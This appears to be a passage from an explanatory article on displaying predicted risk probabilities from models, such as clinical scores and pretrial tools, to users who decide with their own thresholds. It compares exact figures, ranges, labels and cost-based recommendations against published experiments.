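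Clinical scores need the same check. The intensive-care system with two cut-offs also sorted patients into five equal bands by predicted probability. In the 20–40% band, 4.5% of patients died, and in the 40–60% band, 57.7% did. Either the probabilities were badly calibrated or the model was predicting a broader event than death. Either way, a nurse who read "30%" as a 30% chance of dying would greatly overestimate the risk. Showing the band with its observed death rate would be less precise but more accurate.

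### Four ways to show the figure

The next table compares four designs for a patient with a 14% risk and a user whose threshold is 10%. For each design, it lists which of the experiments above came closest to testing it.

| Display | Example | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | "14%" | Cao and colleagues: percentages and no figure | People didn't follow the system more when its confidence was higher |
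| Rounded figure with a range | "About 15%, probably 10–20%" | Parikh and colleagues: a range of months | Better estimates, same referrals |
| Label with the figure beside it | "Medium risk, 14%" | Parikh and colleagues: a relative label and a range | Perhaps slightly better estimates than the range alone, same referrals |
| Recommendation from the user's own costs | "Act: 14% is above your threshold of 10%" | None | Unknown |

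Showing the exact probability is the safest choice when users have different thresholds, as long as the model is well calibrated. If it isn't, recalibrating the model will usually help more than rounding the probability.

No study here directly tested showing a range around a probability; Parikh and colleagues showed a range of survival times. A range around a probability is useful mainly to someone who can wait for more evidence, and it could distract people. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), participants saw a numerical forecast with a label for the forecaster's confidence, and the label affected their decisions most near the point where the better choice changed. A low-confidence label made them more likely to choose a shutdown at a stated chance of 25%, and less likely at 50% or 75%. They seem to have treated the numbers as less extreme than they were, which is a mistake if the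 forecaster has already allowed for the uncertainty.

A label with the probability beside it lets people find urgent cases quickly and still apply their own thresholds. But the label could pull them towards the designer's threshold. For example, the clinic in the first example might hesitate over "Medium risk, 14%" even though it should act. A neutral label, or a mark at the user's own threshold, would avoid this.

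A recommendation based on the user's own costs would solve the problem of hidden edges, because the software would compare p with that user's C/L. The pretrial tool comes close, but uses the jurisdiction's tolerance for risk instead of the judge's. *Web-Based Personalized Machine Learning Recommendations to Enhance Shared Decision-Making* describes a prostate-screening trial in which patients answered questions about their values before seeing a recommendation. However, the software predicted what each patient would choose, judging by similar patients, so its recommendations would repeat any mistakes those patients had made about the risks. Calculating the better choice from stated costs avoids that, although people may find it hard to put a number on a missed cancer or a night in jail.

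Even a good recommendation should appear with the probability, because the person deciding may have information that the model didn't use. Suppose the model estimates a patient's risk at 8% and the threshold for acting is 10%, so it recommends not acting. A nurse then notices a new symptom that doubles the odds, from 8:92 to 16:92, which raises the risk to about 15%. The nurse can see that the symptom is enough to change the decision if the screen shows the 8%, but not if it shows only "low risk" or "no action needed". The display should also list the information the model has already used, so that the nurse doesn't count the same symptom twice.
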